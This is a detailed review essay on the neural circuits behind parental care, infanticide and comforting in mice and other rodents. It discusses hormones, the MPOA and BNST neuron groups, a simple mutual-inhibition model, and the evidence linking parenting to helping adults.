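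The researchers used light to impose different rhythms on mouse neurons. The neurons kept releasing dopamine at a rhythm close to the rat's, but release soon faded at one close to the mouse's. Male mice should therefore have more prolactin than male rats, and their blood contained more than four times as much. Prolactin also excited 11 of 13 galanin neurons in slices from male mice. Changing the rhythm in living mice altered both their prolactin levels and their paternal behavior, and prolactin injections led rat fathers to care for pups.

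However, virgin male mice had as much prolactin as fathers did, so a rise in prolactin cannot explain why males switch from attacking pups to caring for them. High prolactin seems to make paternal care possible, with something else triggering it.

Androgens such as testosterone work against care in the same neurons. Logeman and colleagues deleted the androgen receptor from galanin neurons in eight adult virgin males. These males then groomed pups more and did not attack them. Fewer virgin females retrieved pups when they had an always-active androgen receptor. Yet gene activity in the galanin neurons that use *Calcr* hardly differed between fathers and virgin males. Logeman and colleagues therefore suspect that fatherhood changes the signals these neurons receive more than it changes the neurons themselves.

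### Oxytocin and the start of mothering

Jamieson and Kohl report that oxytocin delivered to the brain promotes maternal behavior in rats and sheep, and that blocking it delays the behavior. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor are slower to begin caring for pups, but their deficits after that are "surprisingly subtle". Oxytocin is therefore less necessary for care than its reputation might suggest.

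Mouse mothers without oxytocin receptors in the MPOA retrieved pups and crouched over them normally in an experiment discussed by Feller, McGinity and Cafferty (2025) in *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain*. Their pups were underweight, which the experimenters attributed mainly to poor milk production. Feller and colleagues note that the experiment used few measures of care, so it could have missed other problems, such as trouble staying attentive.

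Oxytocin may speed the start of mothering partly by changing how adults respond to sound. Isolated pups give ultrasonic distress calls, which inexperienced virgin mice ignore. In *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour* (2021), Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues housed virgin females with a mother and her litter and recorded from the virgins' left auditory cortex. Responses to pup calls grew over several days, until the virgins began retrieving pups.

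The team also recorded from the paraventricular nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that contains oxytocin neurons. Its activity correlated with the cortex's responses to pup calls even before the virgins retrieved any pups. Silencing the oxytocin neurons when virgins first moved in with the family delayed retrieval, but made little difference once the virgins had started retrieving.

Ovarian hormones also seem to affect the start of maternal care more than its continuation. Feller and colleagues report that removing a mother rat's ovaries within 24 hours of giving birth made her lick and groom her pups less, but removing them two or three days after birth did not eliminate maternal behavior. Progesterone given late in pregnancy inhibits the start of maternal behavior, but a mother rat does not abandon her young when her own progesterone peaks again around the tenth day after birth.

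Prolactin may be an exception. In the experiment that also measured wheel running, researchers deleted the prolactin receptor before the females mated, so the result cannot show whether an established mother still needs it.

### Learning to care without pregnancy

Adults can also start caring for pups without becoming parents, through repeated exposure to them. This process, called sensitization, can turn an indifferent or even aggressive adult into a reliable caregiver. Jamieson and Kohl report that it works in virgin female rodents without ovaries and in females without a pituitary gland. The behavior can then last for weeks or months.

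The time required in rats ranges from one day for 20-day-old females to seven days for adult males, according to *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* (2024). Mice learn faster. In *Wired for motherhood* (2015), virgin females that spent two hours a day with pups for two days then retrieved them as quickly as mothers did. Virgins that had lived with a mother and her pups since the birth were as quick from the first test. But neither group developed the aggression that mothers show in defending their young, so experience reproduced only part of the maternal state.

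Sensitization may still involve hormones, so the *Roadmap* review goes too far in taking it as evidence that maternal behavior is independent of hormonal control. Removing the ovaries and pituitary eliminates the main sources of estradiol, progesterone and prolactin, but the hypothalamus still makes oxytocin, and the brain can make some estradiol. Jamieson and Kohl also report that oxytocin signaling increases during sensitization, and that activating oxytocin neurons makes virgin female mice retrieve pups. Experience may therefore act through some of the same chemical signals as pregnancy. It also weakens pathways that make pups aversive.

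Virgin mice can also learn by watching. Carcea and colleagues filmed virgins living with mothers and found that they began retrieving pups earlier with the mother present than when alone with the pups. Mothers chased virgins that had left the nest back into it, sometimes hundreds of times while they lived together. The more a mother did this on the first day, the more likely the virgin was to retrieve pups by the end of that day.

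To separate the effect of watching from that of physical contact, the team tested virgins that did not live with a family. Each watched a mother retrieve pups ten times a day for four days, in some cases through a barrier, and was then tested alone. In another experiment in the table, virgins received either an oxytocin blocker or saline in the left auditory cortex before watching.

| What the virgin experienced | Virgins that began retrieving |
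|---|---|
| No barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Transparent barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| Transparent barrier, virgin without oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |
| Transparent barrier, saline in left auditory cortex | 7 of 9 |
| Transparent barrier, oxytocin blocker in left auditory cortex | 2 of 10 |

The difference between the transparent and opaque barriers is good evidence that sight mattered. The team also found a connection from a visual area of the midbrain to the oxytocin neurons. When they stimulated this connection in virgins while mothers retrieved pups behind an opaque barrier, four of five virgins started retrieving, compared with one of six controls. These groups are very small, but the result is consistent with the other evidence.

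It is less clear what the virgins learned. They might have copied the mother's actions, or the sight of another mouse might have made them more responsive to pups in general. Jamieson and Kohl mention a 2026 preprint that supports the second explanation. There, mice became more parental after watching videos of adult mice that were not caring for pups. If this result holds up, virgins may already be able to retrieve pups and need only the right kind of social arousal to begin.

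### Care at two weeks of age

Young mice start caring for pups before they can have any of their own. *Overnight circuit remodelling drives juvenile alloparental care* (2025) reports that this behavior appears abruptly between the 14th and 15th days after birth. It does not depend on earlier social experience, and Jamieson and Kohl add that it does not depend on ovarian hormones either. The galanin neurons begin responding specifically to pups at the same time, and silencing them stops juveniles from caring for pups.

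The neurons' inputs also change overnight. In 14-day-old mice, galanin neurons receive signals from a dense, immature network. By the next day, they have fewer connections, arranged much as in adults. Microglia, immune cells in the brain that can remove connections between neurons, appear to cause this change. When researchers eliminated the microglia, the connections did not reorganize and the young mice did not begin caring for pups.

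Both male and female juveniles care for pups, but most males attack them as virgin adults and may care for them again as fathers. The same galanin neurons are important for care at every stage tested, in juveniles, virgin females, mothers and fathers. Both findings suggest that hormones and experience act mostly on an existing circuit, rather than building a new one when a male becomes a father.

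A virgin female's circuit can produce care, but pregnancy changes the circuit as well as activating it. Pregnancy gives galanin neurons lasting new inputs and makes nearby cells sensitive to oxytocin. Females that miss the hormonal preparation do not catch up at birth.

Searching for a caring circuit by activity alone is therefore risky. The neurons that respond to pups only in mothers would look irrelevant in a virgin mouse, but activating them makes her retrieve pups sooner. Counting active galanin neurons late in pregnancy would make the circuit seem less important than before, even though the mouse is becoming a better caregiver.

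## What decides whether an adult cares for an infant, ignores it or attacks it?

To kill a pup, an adult has to approach and bite it, which takes more than a lack of interest in caring for it. Killing can also benefit the adult. Miyamichi notes that nursing usually suppresses a female's reproductive cycle, so a male that kills her litter can mate with her sooner. Autry, Wu and colleagues write in *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* (2021) that females of many species kill or neglect young when food is scarce or predators are common. In 2020, Kohl cited evidence that attacking infants is an active process with its own circuits. If so, how a mouse treats a pup depends on two opposing systems, and a change in either could turn an attacker into a caregiver.

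### The sense that sets off attacks

Mice have a second organ of smell, the vomeronasal organ. It detects chemicals that barely evaporate, including some in pups' saliva, so a mouse has to touch a pup to sense them. Jamieson and Kohl report that virgin males care for pups instead of attacking them if researchers remove this organ or disable it genetically. According to *Social Network Plasticity of Mice Parental Behavior*, removing it also suppresses attacks by mated males living with a pregnant female.

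Vomeronasal signals therefore probably help repress the capacity for care that Dulac inferred in male mice. Virgin females also have a vomeronasal organ but usually tend pups, so their brains must respond to its signals differently. Besides smell, the feel of parts of a pup's body, such as its limbs, contributes to attacks by males.

Vomeronasal signals reach the medial amygdala, and damage there makes male rats care for pups they would otherwise kill. But Jamieson and Kohl warn against treating the region as simply opposed to parenting. Activating certain inhibitory neurons there with light makes female mice groom pups. Weak stimulation does the same in males, but stronger stimulation can make them kill pups. These neurons may include separate groups for care and attack that respond at different intensities.

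### Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other

Most research on infanticide has used males. Long Mei, Dayu Lin and colleagues looked for the cause in females (*Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, 2023). Miyamichi explains that they used Rockland-Swiss mice, a strain in which virgin females are especially likely to kill pups. According to the researchers' institution, NYU Langone Health, they traced the MPOA's connections, then stimulated seven connected regions in live mice to see which would trigger attacks. The most promising was the principal nucleus of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST).

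*Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that blocking this nucleus prevented infanticide almost 100% of the time. Activating it with light made females kill pups in nearly all trials, within a second of the stimulation, though they rarely attacked other adults. Mothers killed pups as readily as females without young did, so pregnancy and birth had not removed their capacity to attack. Maternal behavior returned to normal when the light went off. The cells responsible express *Esr1*, as do the MPOA neurons most important for retrieving pups.

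Mei and colleagues activated the axons of one group of *Esr1* neurons in brain slices while recording from the other group. Miyamichi reports that each group directly inhibited most of the cells in the other. In living mice, silencing the connection from the MPOA to the BNST led to infanticide, and activating it prevented infanticide. Manipulating the connection from the BNST to the MPOA had the opposite effects in virgin females.

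The balance between the groups changes when a female becomes a mother. Her MPOA neurons become more excitable, and her BNST neurons become much less excitable. Serotonin may also contribute. Xiao, Chen and colleagues found that serotonin neurons projecting to the MPOA promote care in mothers, while others projecting to the BNST make virgin females interact with pups less (*Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*). Jamieson and Kohl report that the two groups of *Esr1* neurons also oppose each other in males.

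This is strong evidence that the BNST neurons are necessary and sufficient for infanticide in these females. It is less certain that the neurons are specific to infanticide. Wang and colleagues report that silencing *Esr1* neurons in the same nucleus of male mice suppresses both mating and fighting. The neurons also help males tell the sexes apart. The nucleus may contain specialized subgroups, or the same cells may have different functions in males and females. The MPOA's *Esr1* neurons also affect behaviors other than parenting. Both regions could therefore be part of more general circuitry for choosing among social behaviors, including between care and attack. Lin cautions that it is unclear whether the two regions have the same roles in humans.

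### The perifornical neurons

A second candidate for an attack system lies in the perifornical area, a small part of the hypothalamus. Autry and colleagues found it by comparing c-Fos activity in five virgin males that had attacked pups with that in three fathers and three mothers that had cared for pups. The perifornical area differed most between the two groups. In the attackers, just over half of the active cells there expressed the gene for urocortin-3, a signaling molecule.

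These urocortin-3 neurons were unusually selective. They showed no significant c-Fos activity after mice fought other males, defended a litter, hunted, ate or were stressed. Other neurons in the perifornical area did respond to fighting and stress, so measuring the region as a whole would have hidden the difference. The evidence for females is more limited, because only three of the virgin females attacked pups.

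The team then used light to silence the urocortin-3 neurons in eight virgin males that had been attacking pups. Fewer of them attacked, and those that did took longer to start. They still fought adult intruders as usual and investigated pups for as long as before. They did not become more parental, but the five-minute tests may have been too short to show such a change, since male mice typically begin retrieving pups after four to seven minutes.

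In virgin females, activating the neurons mostly produced neglect. The researchers used engineered receptors to activate them in 11 females, which then retrieved 18% of their pups, compared with 70% for ten controls. These 11 females also spent less time in the nest and did less nest building. A few attacked pups. As a group, they investigated pups as much as the controls did, so they were not simply avoiding them.

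Autry and colleagues also stimulated the neurons' axons in three target areas, again in virgin females.

| Target of the axons | Effect of activating them |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial hypothalamus | Shorter investigation of pups and less retrieval, but no aggression |
| Lateral septum | Less grooming and retrieval; aggression in 30% of females; escape responses in 2 of 10 |
| Amygdalohippocampal area | Aggression in 55% of females, including biting; much less retrieval and grooming |

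These results resemble the separate effects of the galanin projections. Unlike galanin neurons, urocortin-3 neurons often branch, and about 50–60% of those tested reached both targets in a given pair. Light on one set of axons can send impulses back along a branching neuron and out to its other targets, so the table may understate how distinct the three routes are. Activating the cell bodies had weaker effects than activating the axons in the amygdalohippocampal area. Autry and colleagues suspect this happened because galanin neurons were restraining the urocortin-3 cells, since about half the MPOA neurons that send signals to these cells make galanin.

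*Sex-specific hypothalamic neural projection activity drives caregiving in mice* (Carta, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examined the connection from the galanin neurons to the perifornical area. Jamieson and Kohl report that, in females, this connection responded to live pups and their smell, but not to recorded pup calls or pup-like objects. Most galanin neurons are inhibitory, so the connection could suppress the tendency to neglect or attack when a real pup is present.

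### A model of the switch

Mutual inhibition could make a mouse's behavior change abruptly even though the signals reaching its brain change gradually. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers. Let C be the activity of the neurons that promote care, and A the activity of those that promote attack. Each group receives an outside input, I_C or I_A, representing everything from hormones to the smell of a pup. Each also inhibits the other with strength w:

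C = max(0, I_C − wA)

A = max(0, I_A − wC)

The "max" keeps activity from falling below zero. We set w = 2 and I_A = 1 and vary only the input to the care neurons.

If only the attack neurons are active, A = 1. The care neurons then receive I_C − 2, so they stay silent until I_C exceeds 2. If only the care neurons are active, C = I_C. The attack neurons then receive 1 − 2I_C, so they stay silent until I_C falls below 0.5. Only attack is stable when I_C is below 0.5, and only care is stable when it is above 2. Between these values, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on the mouse's history.

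| I_C | If the mouse was attacking | If the mouse was caring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Attack (A = 1, C = 0) | Attack (A = 1, C = 0) |
| 1.2 | Attack (A = 1, C = 0) | Care (A = 0, C = 1.2) |
| 2.1 | Care (A = 0, C = 2.1) | Care (A = 0, C = 2.1) |

The two groups can also balance each other in the middle range, but this balance is unstable. At I_C = 1, both equations hold if A and C are each 1/3. If C then rises by 0.01, A falls by 0.02, which raises C to 0.04 above its starting value. The difference keeps growing until the attack neurons are silent.

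Now suppose I_C rises slowly in a mouse that attacks pups. Nothing changes at 0.5 or at 1.9. At 2.1, the care neurons become slightly active, with C = 0.1. This lowers A to 0.8, which raises C to 0.5. The attack neurons then fall silent, and C jumps to 2.1. The small rise in I_C from 1.9 to 2.1 has switched the mouse from attacking pups to caring for them. Returning I_C to 1.9 does not undo the switch, because the mouse keeps caring for pups until I_C drops below 0.5.

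Mutual inhibition does not always produce such a switch. With w = 0.5, both groups would be active throughout the middle range, and the balance would shift smoothly from attack to care. The recordings by Mei and colleagues show that the two groups inhibit each other, but this alone does not establish that the inhibition is strong enough to create two stable states.

Some of the experimental results do fit the model. Autry and colleagues found that virgin females that first met pups with the laser off began caring for them, and activating the urocortin-3 neurons in later sessions no longer stopped this care. The researchers therefore had to begin every experiment with the laser on. In the males, attacks were still less common the day after the silencing, with the light off. Similarly, in the model at I_C = 1.2, silencing the attack neurons lets the care neurons become active, and they then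 keep the attack neurons silent.

The model can also explain why the mothers in Mei's experiment killed pups during stimulation but cared for them again afterward. If a mother has I_C = 2.5, a strong enough temporary input to the attack neurons will silence the care neurons. Once that input ends, care is the only stable state.

But the model predicts that males should start caring for pups when their attack neurons stop firing, and Autry and colleagues did not see this. The effects also lasted for a day or more, which makes continuous activity in one group of neurons a less likely explanation than a lasting change in the connections, which Autry and colleagues favor. The model doesn't explain neglect well either, because one group is always active when I_A is fixed at 1. An adult might ignore pups because both inputs are weak, or because something suppresses its interest, as the urocortin-3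 projection to the ventromedial hypothalamus seems to do.

### What mating changes in males

Male mice gradually stop attacking pups after mating, even pups that are not their own. In *Synaptic plasticity in the medial preoptic area of male mice*, Ito, Sato and colleagues (2025) looked for the brain change that precedes this. They compared virgins with expectant fathers, which had mated and lived with a female until late in her pregnancy but had never met pups. They also studied males that had spent three days with their own young.

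The researchers made certain medial amygdala neurons sensitive to light and recorded from cells in the central MPOA, most of which made galanin. Shining light on the amygdala neurons' axons produced both excitatory and inhibitory currents. Inhibition dominated in 10 of 12 cells from virgins (83.3%), but in only 3 of 14 from expectant fathers (21.4%). The cells came from only four virgins and three expectant fathers. Recordings with electrical stimulation also showed weaker inhibition in expectant fathers, including in cells confirmed to make galanin. Mating alone did not weaken the inhibition, and neither did living with a pregnant female without having mated with her.

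In the model, less inhibition of the MPOA would mean a larger I_C. To test whether reducing this inhibition affects behavior, Ito and colleagues used light to silence the amygdala's connection to the MPOA in eight virgin males while pups were present. Fewer of them attacked the pups than in a group of ten controls. The effect continued in a later test without the light, although the team retested only five of the males.

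Silencing the connection did not exactly reproduce the change in expectant fathers. In brain slices, silencing made spontaneous inhibitory signals in the MPOA more frequent, whereas these signals were less frequent in expectant fathers. Ito and colleagues think the silencing may have worked partly by releasing other local inhibitory neurons. The experiment therefore supports a role for this connection in attacks better than it supports their account of what changes in expectant fathers.

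About half of expectant fathers still attack pups, while almost no established fathers do. A second change seems to come from contact with pups. Males that had lived with their young had stronger inhibition in another part of the BNST, the rhomboid nucleus, which is active during infanticide. Damaging the central MPOA removed this extra inhibition.

Virgin males that had regularly met pups since they were 28 days old also retrieved pups rather than attacking them. They had the second change but not the first, weaker inhibition from the amygdala, so a male can become parental without it. Mating and early contact with pups seem to lead males to care by different routes, which makes it harder to identify a single switch that must be on in every caring male.

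Oxytocin also matters more in fathers than in mothers. Miyamichi reports that deleting the oxytocin gene in the paraventricular nucleus makes males retrieve fewer pups and spend less time caring for them. Activating oxytocin neurons there stops virgin males from attacking pups and makes them care for them, as long as the neurons can make oxytocin. Activating these neurons also increases activity in the MPOA's *Calcr* neurons and reduces it in the perifornical urocortin-3 neurons, and both changes favor care. The oxytocin neurons receive more excitatory input from another part of the hypothalamus in fathers than in virgin males.

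Fathers can still return to attacking infants. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that activating neurons that project from the amygdalohippocampal area to the MPOA makes both fathers and expectant fathers more likely to attack. Oxytocin normally restrains these neurons. Because the neurons are excitatory and the MPOA promotes care, they presumably excite MPOA cells other than those that drive parenting, perhaps cells that inhibit the parenting cells.

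### Hunger, stress and company

A virgin female that normally tolerates pups may attack them when she is hungry. Cao and colleagues traced this to the MPOA in a 2025 paper, *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*. Hunger activates hypothalamic neurons that make agouti-related peptide. According to Neuroscience News' *Hungry Brain Rewrites Emotional Priorities*, these neurons also release neuropeptide Y, which inhibits MPOA neurons. Jamieson and Kohl add that activating the hunger neurons artificially can also lead to neglect or attack, so a shortage of food is not necessary.

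How likely hunger is to make a female aggressive depends on her ratio of progesterone to estradiol, which changes over her reproductive cycle. Hunger and these hormones both act on a type of ion channel that sets how active and excitable MPOA neurons are. In terms of the model, hormones would determine how close a female is to the threshold, and hunger would push her across it.

Repeated contact with pups can prevent hungry virgin females from attacking them. The presence of pups can in turn reduce how much a hungry mouse eats, and activating excitatory MPOA neurons suppresses feeding.

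Stress has similar effects. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments on virgin female rats without ovaries that were first treated with hormones. Injecting their brains with corticotropin-releasing hormone, which helps start the body's stress response, reduced retrieval and grooming, and higher doses caused infanticide. Rats with previous experience of pups were less affected and did not kill them. The hormone mainly disrupts nursing and retrieval when it acts in the MPOA, but causes neglect when it acts in one part of the BNST.

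Stress may also disrupt care through the perifornical urocortin-3 neurons, which receive direct input from cells that make a stress hormone. However, Autry and colleagues found that brief restraint did not activate these neurons. Stress may need to last longer, or coincide with contact with a pup, to affect them. Mothers are also fairly resistant to stress. When threatened, a mother mouse will often run toward an exposed pup and carry it to safety rather than flee.

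Living conditions can also change how males treat young. *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* (2026) studied striped mice, in which some males care for pups while others ignore or kill them. Group housing increased the activity of the *Agouti* gene in MPOA neurons, and males with more *Agouti* activity gave less care. When the researchers increased the gene's activity in males that had tolerated pups, those males became less caring and more likely to kill them.

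The protein made by the *Agouti* gene is different from the similarly named agouti-related peptide in hunger neurons. *Agouti* activity changed with long-term housing conditions rather than with hunger or the availability of food, so it may affect a male's behavior for much longer than a missed meal would. The researchers conclude that males differ in how their brains regulate care, rather than in whether they have the capacity for it.

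How far this extends beyond mice is uncertain. Li (2024) notes that virgin mandarin voles of both sexes may either care for pups or kill them, so the usual difference between male and female laboratory mice is not a general rule. Jamieson and Kohl cite work on voles and oldfield mice suggesting that species can differ in parental behavior because they regulate a shared circuit differently, but consider it unclear whether this holds across mammals.

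## Does the parental circuit serve only offspring?

Mice groom one another as well as their pups. They groom a companion more than usual after it has been stressed, and neuroscientists use this allogrooming as a measure of comforting. Yuhan Sun, Hong and Wu (2026), in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, restrained mice briefly and then returned them to a companion. Male companions began grooming them soon afterward and groomed most five to ten minutes into the reunion. Earlier experiments had found that such contact reduces the recipient's stress.

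If the MPOA cells that drive parenting also drive comforting, they are not dedicated to parenting, but they could still be dedicated to care. That would make them better candidates for a general caring circuit than cells that respond only to pups. Cells that also drive mating or control body temperature would not be dedicated to care.

### Cells that mice use for both pups and adults

In *Shared neural substrates of prosocial and parenting behaviors* (Fangmiao Sun et al., *Nature*, March 2026), Hong's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for cells involved in both behaviors. Mice that did more parenting also groomed stressed adults more, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain's Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* adds that general sociability did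 not explain the link.

This correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also manipulated the MPOA and found that doing so could increase or decrease the grooming of stressed adults. They then labeled the MPOA cells that were active while mice interacted with pups. When they silenced those cells, the mice comforted stressed adults less. Silencing the cells that had been active during comforting also made mice groom pups less.

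The two silencing experiments are good evidence that some of the same cells contribute to both parenting and comforting, but they don't show what those cells do. The abstract mentions only pup grooming in the reverse experiment, and grooming is the one action that the two behaviors obviously share. The shared cells might therefore promote grooming another mouse rather than care in general. Testing whether silencing the comforting cells also disrupts pup retrieval would help distinguish these possibilities.

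The abstract describes the two groups of cells as "partially overlapping" but gives no percentage. Wu and colleagues' figures offer a rough comparison. An overlap near 70%, as when a mouse repeats one behavior, would suggest that the MPOA responds to pups and distressed adults in almost the same way. An overlap of 20–30%, as between parenting and mating, would mean that comforting is no closer to parenting than mating is.

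Fangmiao Sun and colleagues also found that a pathway from the MPOA to the ventral tegmental area (VTA) controls both behaviors, and that dopamine is released in the nucleus accumbens during both. UCLA Health interprets this as a sign that helping is intrinsically rewarding. These findings are weaker evidence of shared cells, because one pathway can contain several kinds of neuron. This pathway includes the prolactin-sensitive neurons, and *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* describes their projection as specifically active during interactions with pups.

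### Why galanin neurons barely responded to adults

These results seem to conflict with those of Kohl and colleagues, who found that galanin neurons' activity barely changed when a mouse met another adult. The other adults' stress may explain the difference, since Kohl and colleagues recorded ordinary encounters, whereas Fangmiao Sun and colleagues used stressed adults. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* found that mice groomed recently stressed adults more than unstressed ones, regardless of sex or familiarity.

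The two teams also studied different cells. Kohl and colleagues recorded cells that make galanin, but most MPOA cells active during parenting do not make it. Fangmiao Sun and colleagues chose cells by their activity, so their groups could include many that Kohl and colleagues never recorded.

There is direct evidence that some of these other cells respond to adults. In *Parental Brain Through Time*, Kuroda, Fukumitsu and colleagues describe experiments on MPOA neurons that make amylin, a signaling molecule also involved in fullness after eating. After six days alone, female mice had less than 3% of the usual amylin expression in the central MPOA. Expression recovered within two weeks after they rejoined other mice. Reunion activated both the amylin neurons and the *Calcr* neurons, most of which do not make galanin. Reducing either amylin or the calcitonin receptor made the mice seek contact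 less.

These experiments show that the MPOA can respond to adult companions that are not distressed. But seeking contact is different from comforting, and Kuroda and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested behavior that benefits another animal.

It is too early to rule out galanin neurons. Shinozuka and colleagues describe them as mainly responsible for pup grooming, the behavior that decreased when Fangmiao Sun and colleagues silenced the comforting cells. They may also receive signals about touch between adults. Yuhan Sun and colleagues found that being comforted activated the posterior intralaminar nucleus, a part of the thalamus that processes social touch. Jamieson and Kohl report that neurons in this nucleus connect to galanin neurons. Recording from galanin neurons while a mouse grooms a stressed adult would show whether they respond to distress.

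### A vasopressin pathway for comforting

Comforting also depends on cells outside the MPOA. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) injected a painful component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where the mouse could not groom itself. Its cagemate groomed it and licked the injection site. A local anesthetic given with the venom reduced both behaviors, which suggests that the cagemate was responding to the other mouse's pain rather than to the injection.

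The researchers traced this response through three regions. Neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus release vasopressin, a signaling molecule closely related to oxytocin. Vasopressin excites central amygdala neurons that have the V1a receptor, and these neurons project to the VTA. Mice without oxytocin comforted their cagemates normally, but mice without the V1a receptor did not.

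Killing the amygdala neurons made mice slower to start grooming a cagemate in pain, and they groomed it for less time. Their anxiety, general sociability and self-grooming did not change. They also groomed less when the cagemate had received foot shocks, so the neurons are not specific to pain.

Activating the neurons with light made mice approach and groom even an unhurt cagemate. The mice licked the neck only if the cagemate was in pain, so other signals must help determine the target. The light also produced licking movements in mice that were alone. These neurons therefore seem to affect the movements involved in comforting as well as the motivation for it.

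Geng and colleagues call the pathway "dedicated", partly because activating it caused neither fighting nor self-grooming. But the evidence they list for its specificity includes no tests of parenting. Jamieson and Kohl report that delivering vasopressin to rats' brains increases parental care, and that blocking its receptors reduces maternal care. Deleting the V1a receptor gene also impairs maternal behavior in Syrian hamsters. None of these results shows that the central amygdala is responsible, but they make it risky to assume that the vasopressin pathway serves only adults.

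In *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, Fadok (2026) says it is unsettled whether the pathway is dedicated to caregiving or turns social arousal into friendly contact more generally. He recommends testing unfamiliar animals, other relationships and both sexes, since most of the experiments on mechanism used males. Yuhan Sun and colleagues found that stressed females received much less grooming from female companions than stressed males did from males. Among virgin mice, however, females are usually the better caregivers for pups. If one circuit serves both behaviors, it would need to respond differently to pups and adults in the two sexes.

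The vasopressin pathway and the MPOA pathway both reach the VTA, but they may connect to different cells there. Fadok points out that the VTA contains several types of neuron and that researchers have not identified which ones receive the signals from the amygdala.

### Mating and torpor

The MPOA's *Esr1* neurons contribute to mating and torpor as well as parenting, but the gene may mark several specialized groups rather than one general-purpose population. Kuroda and colleagues describe recordings from individual MPOA neurons in which one group responded when a female sniffed a male and a separate group responded as she approached and retrieved pups.

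Other evidence suggests that parenting and mating share some circuitry. Jamieson and Kohl report a partial overlap between the MPOA neurons associated with the two behaviors in marmosets. In mice, Kuroda and colleagues find that the central MPOA is the part most necessary for care. Destroying it on both sides of the brain stopped adults from retrieving pups and led them to kill pups. This area also becomes active when males mate, although it looks strongly selective for care in the lesion results, where feeding, movement, pregnancy, birth and female mating were unaffected. The researchers would have missed the connection to mating if they had examined only female sexual behavior.

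Kuroda and colleagues propose an evolutionary explanation. In many fish and amphibians, males guard the eggs, and the neurons for mammalian parenting may derive from those that ancestral males used to mate, defend a territory and guard eggs. If so, parental care evolved from circuitry that had other uses.

### Did altruism grow out of caring for offspring?

Stephanie Preston, a psychologist who wrote *The Altruistic Urge*, thinks that the urge to help others also has a parental origin. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2024), she describes a system that humans share with other mammals and that evolved to care for offspring. It produces an instinct to help someone who is vulnerable and immediately needs a kind of care the helper knows how to give. Familiarity makes the instinct stronger. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, a study of people, calls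 its findings "preliminary support" for this idea.

Kuroda and colleagues also discuss evidence from tests in which members of 15 primate species, including human children, could give food to others in their group without getting any themselves. The species that gave the most food were those in which animals other than the mother help most with infants. Brain size, pair bonds and cooperative hunting were worse predictors. Chimpanzees gave hardly any food, despite their intelligence.

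Marmoset parents with an infant less than a month old would jump across a 50-centimeter pool of water and open a box to free a trapped infant, even an unrelated one. They rarely did this for a trapped mate, but they did rescue the mate when researchers played recordings of infant calls from the far side of the trap. Kuroda and colleagues infer that helping adults uses the infant-care circuit and requires infant cues to activate it. But mice comfort stressed adults with no infants present, so not every kind of help requires infant cues.

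If comforting evolved from parenting, we would expect the overlap that Fangmiao Sun and colleagues found between the two. But the overlap cannot show which came first, because both behaviors could have evolved from an older social circuit. Kuroda and colleagues also call their own evolutionary assumptions hard to prove.

### Do rodents help for the other animal's sake?

Some researchers doubt that rodents help one another to benefit the recipient. In *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) summarize the objection that an animal may help to relieve its own alarm or to prepare for a possible threat to itself.

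Geng and colleagues' results partly support this. Mice separated by a divider from a cagemate in pain had more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood. A drug that blocks part of the stress response made mice groom the cagemate less. The more mice groomed the cagemate, the less corticosterone both animals had half an hour later. Mice also preferred a chamber in which a laser activated the projection from their amygdala to the VTA. Stress therefore seems to help motivate comforting, and comforting seems to relieve the comforter.

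But when Geng and colleagues let mice choose between a cagemate in pain and an unhurt one, the mice spent more time near the one in pain. A mouse that wanted only to avoid distress could have stayed away. There is also little evidence that mice learn to comfort others because it makes the comforter feel better. Yuhan Sun and colleagues found that males that had comforted a mouse before did not groom stressed companions more as a result. Males that had received comfort did groom others more, including mice that had not comforted them. The lack of a practice effect weakens the self-serving explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an innate behavior could be rewarding without becoming more frequent with practice.

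Another reply is to look for help that requires the helper to do something unpleasant. Prokofeva and colleagues placed three mouse pups on the far side of a pool that was empty or contained 3 or 20 millimeters of water, which mice dislike. They tested ten mothers and ten virgin females that had lived with the mothers since the pregnancy. The virgins were unrelated to the pups, but retrieved them better than the mothers did when the water was 20 millimeters deep.

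This does not mean the virgins cared more. Mothers avoided the water more even when there were no pups behind it, perhaps to save energy while nursing. They were also better at retrieving pups, which the virgins often dropped. Rescue depends on both how strongly an animal is drawn to the pups and how much it dislikes the obstacle, so the number of rescues alone cannot measure the motivation to care.

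In a second experiment, the researchers trained virgin mice to free pups from paper-lidded tubes on the other side of the pool. Four mice opened both tubes in the final test, and all four carried pups out. Prokofeva and colleagues take this as evidence that the mice wanted to rescue the pups and were not merely interested in the tubes.

The researchers compared c-Fos in these four brains with that in three brains from mice that had opened neither tube. Rescuers had more active cells in a preoptic area linked to parenting and in several areas linked to helping adults, including the anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala. However, this analysis treated the two halves of each brain as separate samples. When the researchers accounted for this, only two areas of the brainstem remained significantly more active. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a shared network, and it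 did not test whether any of the regions caused the rescues.

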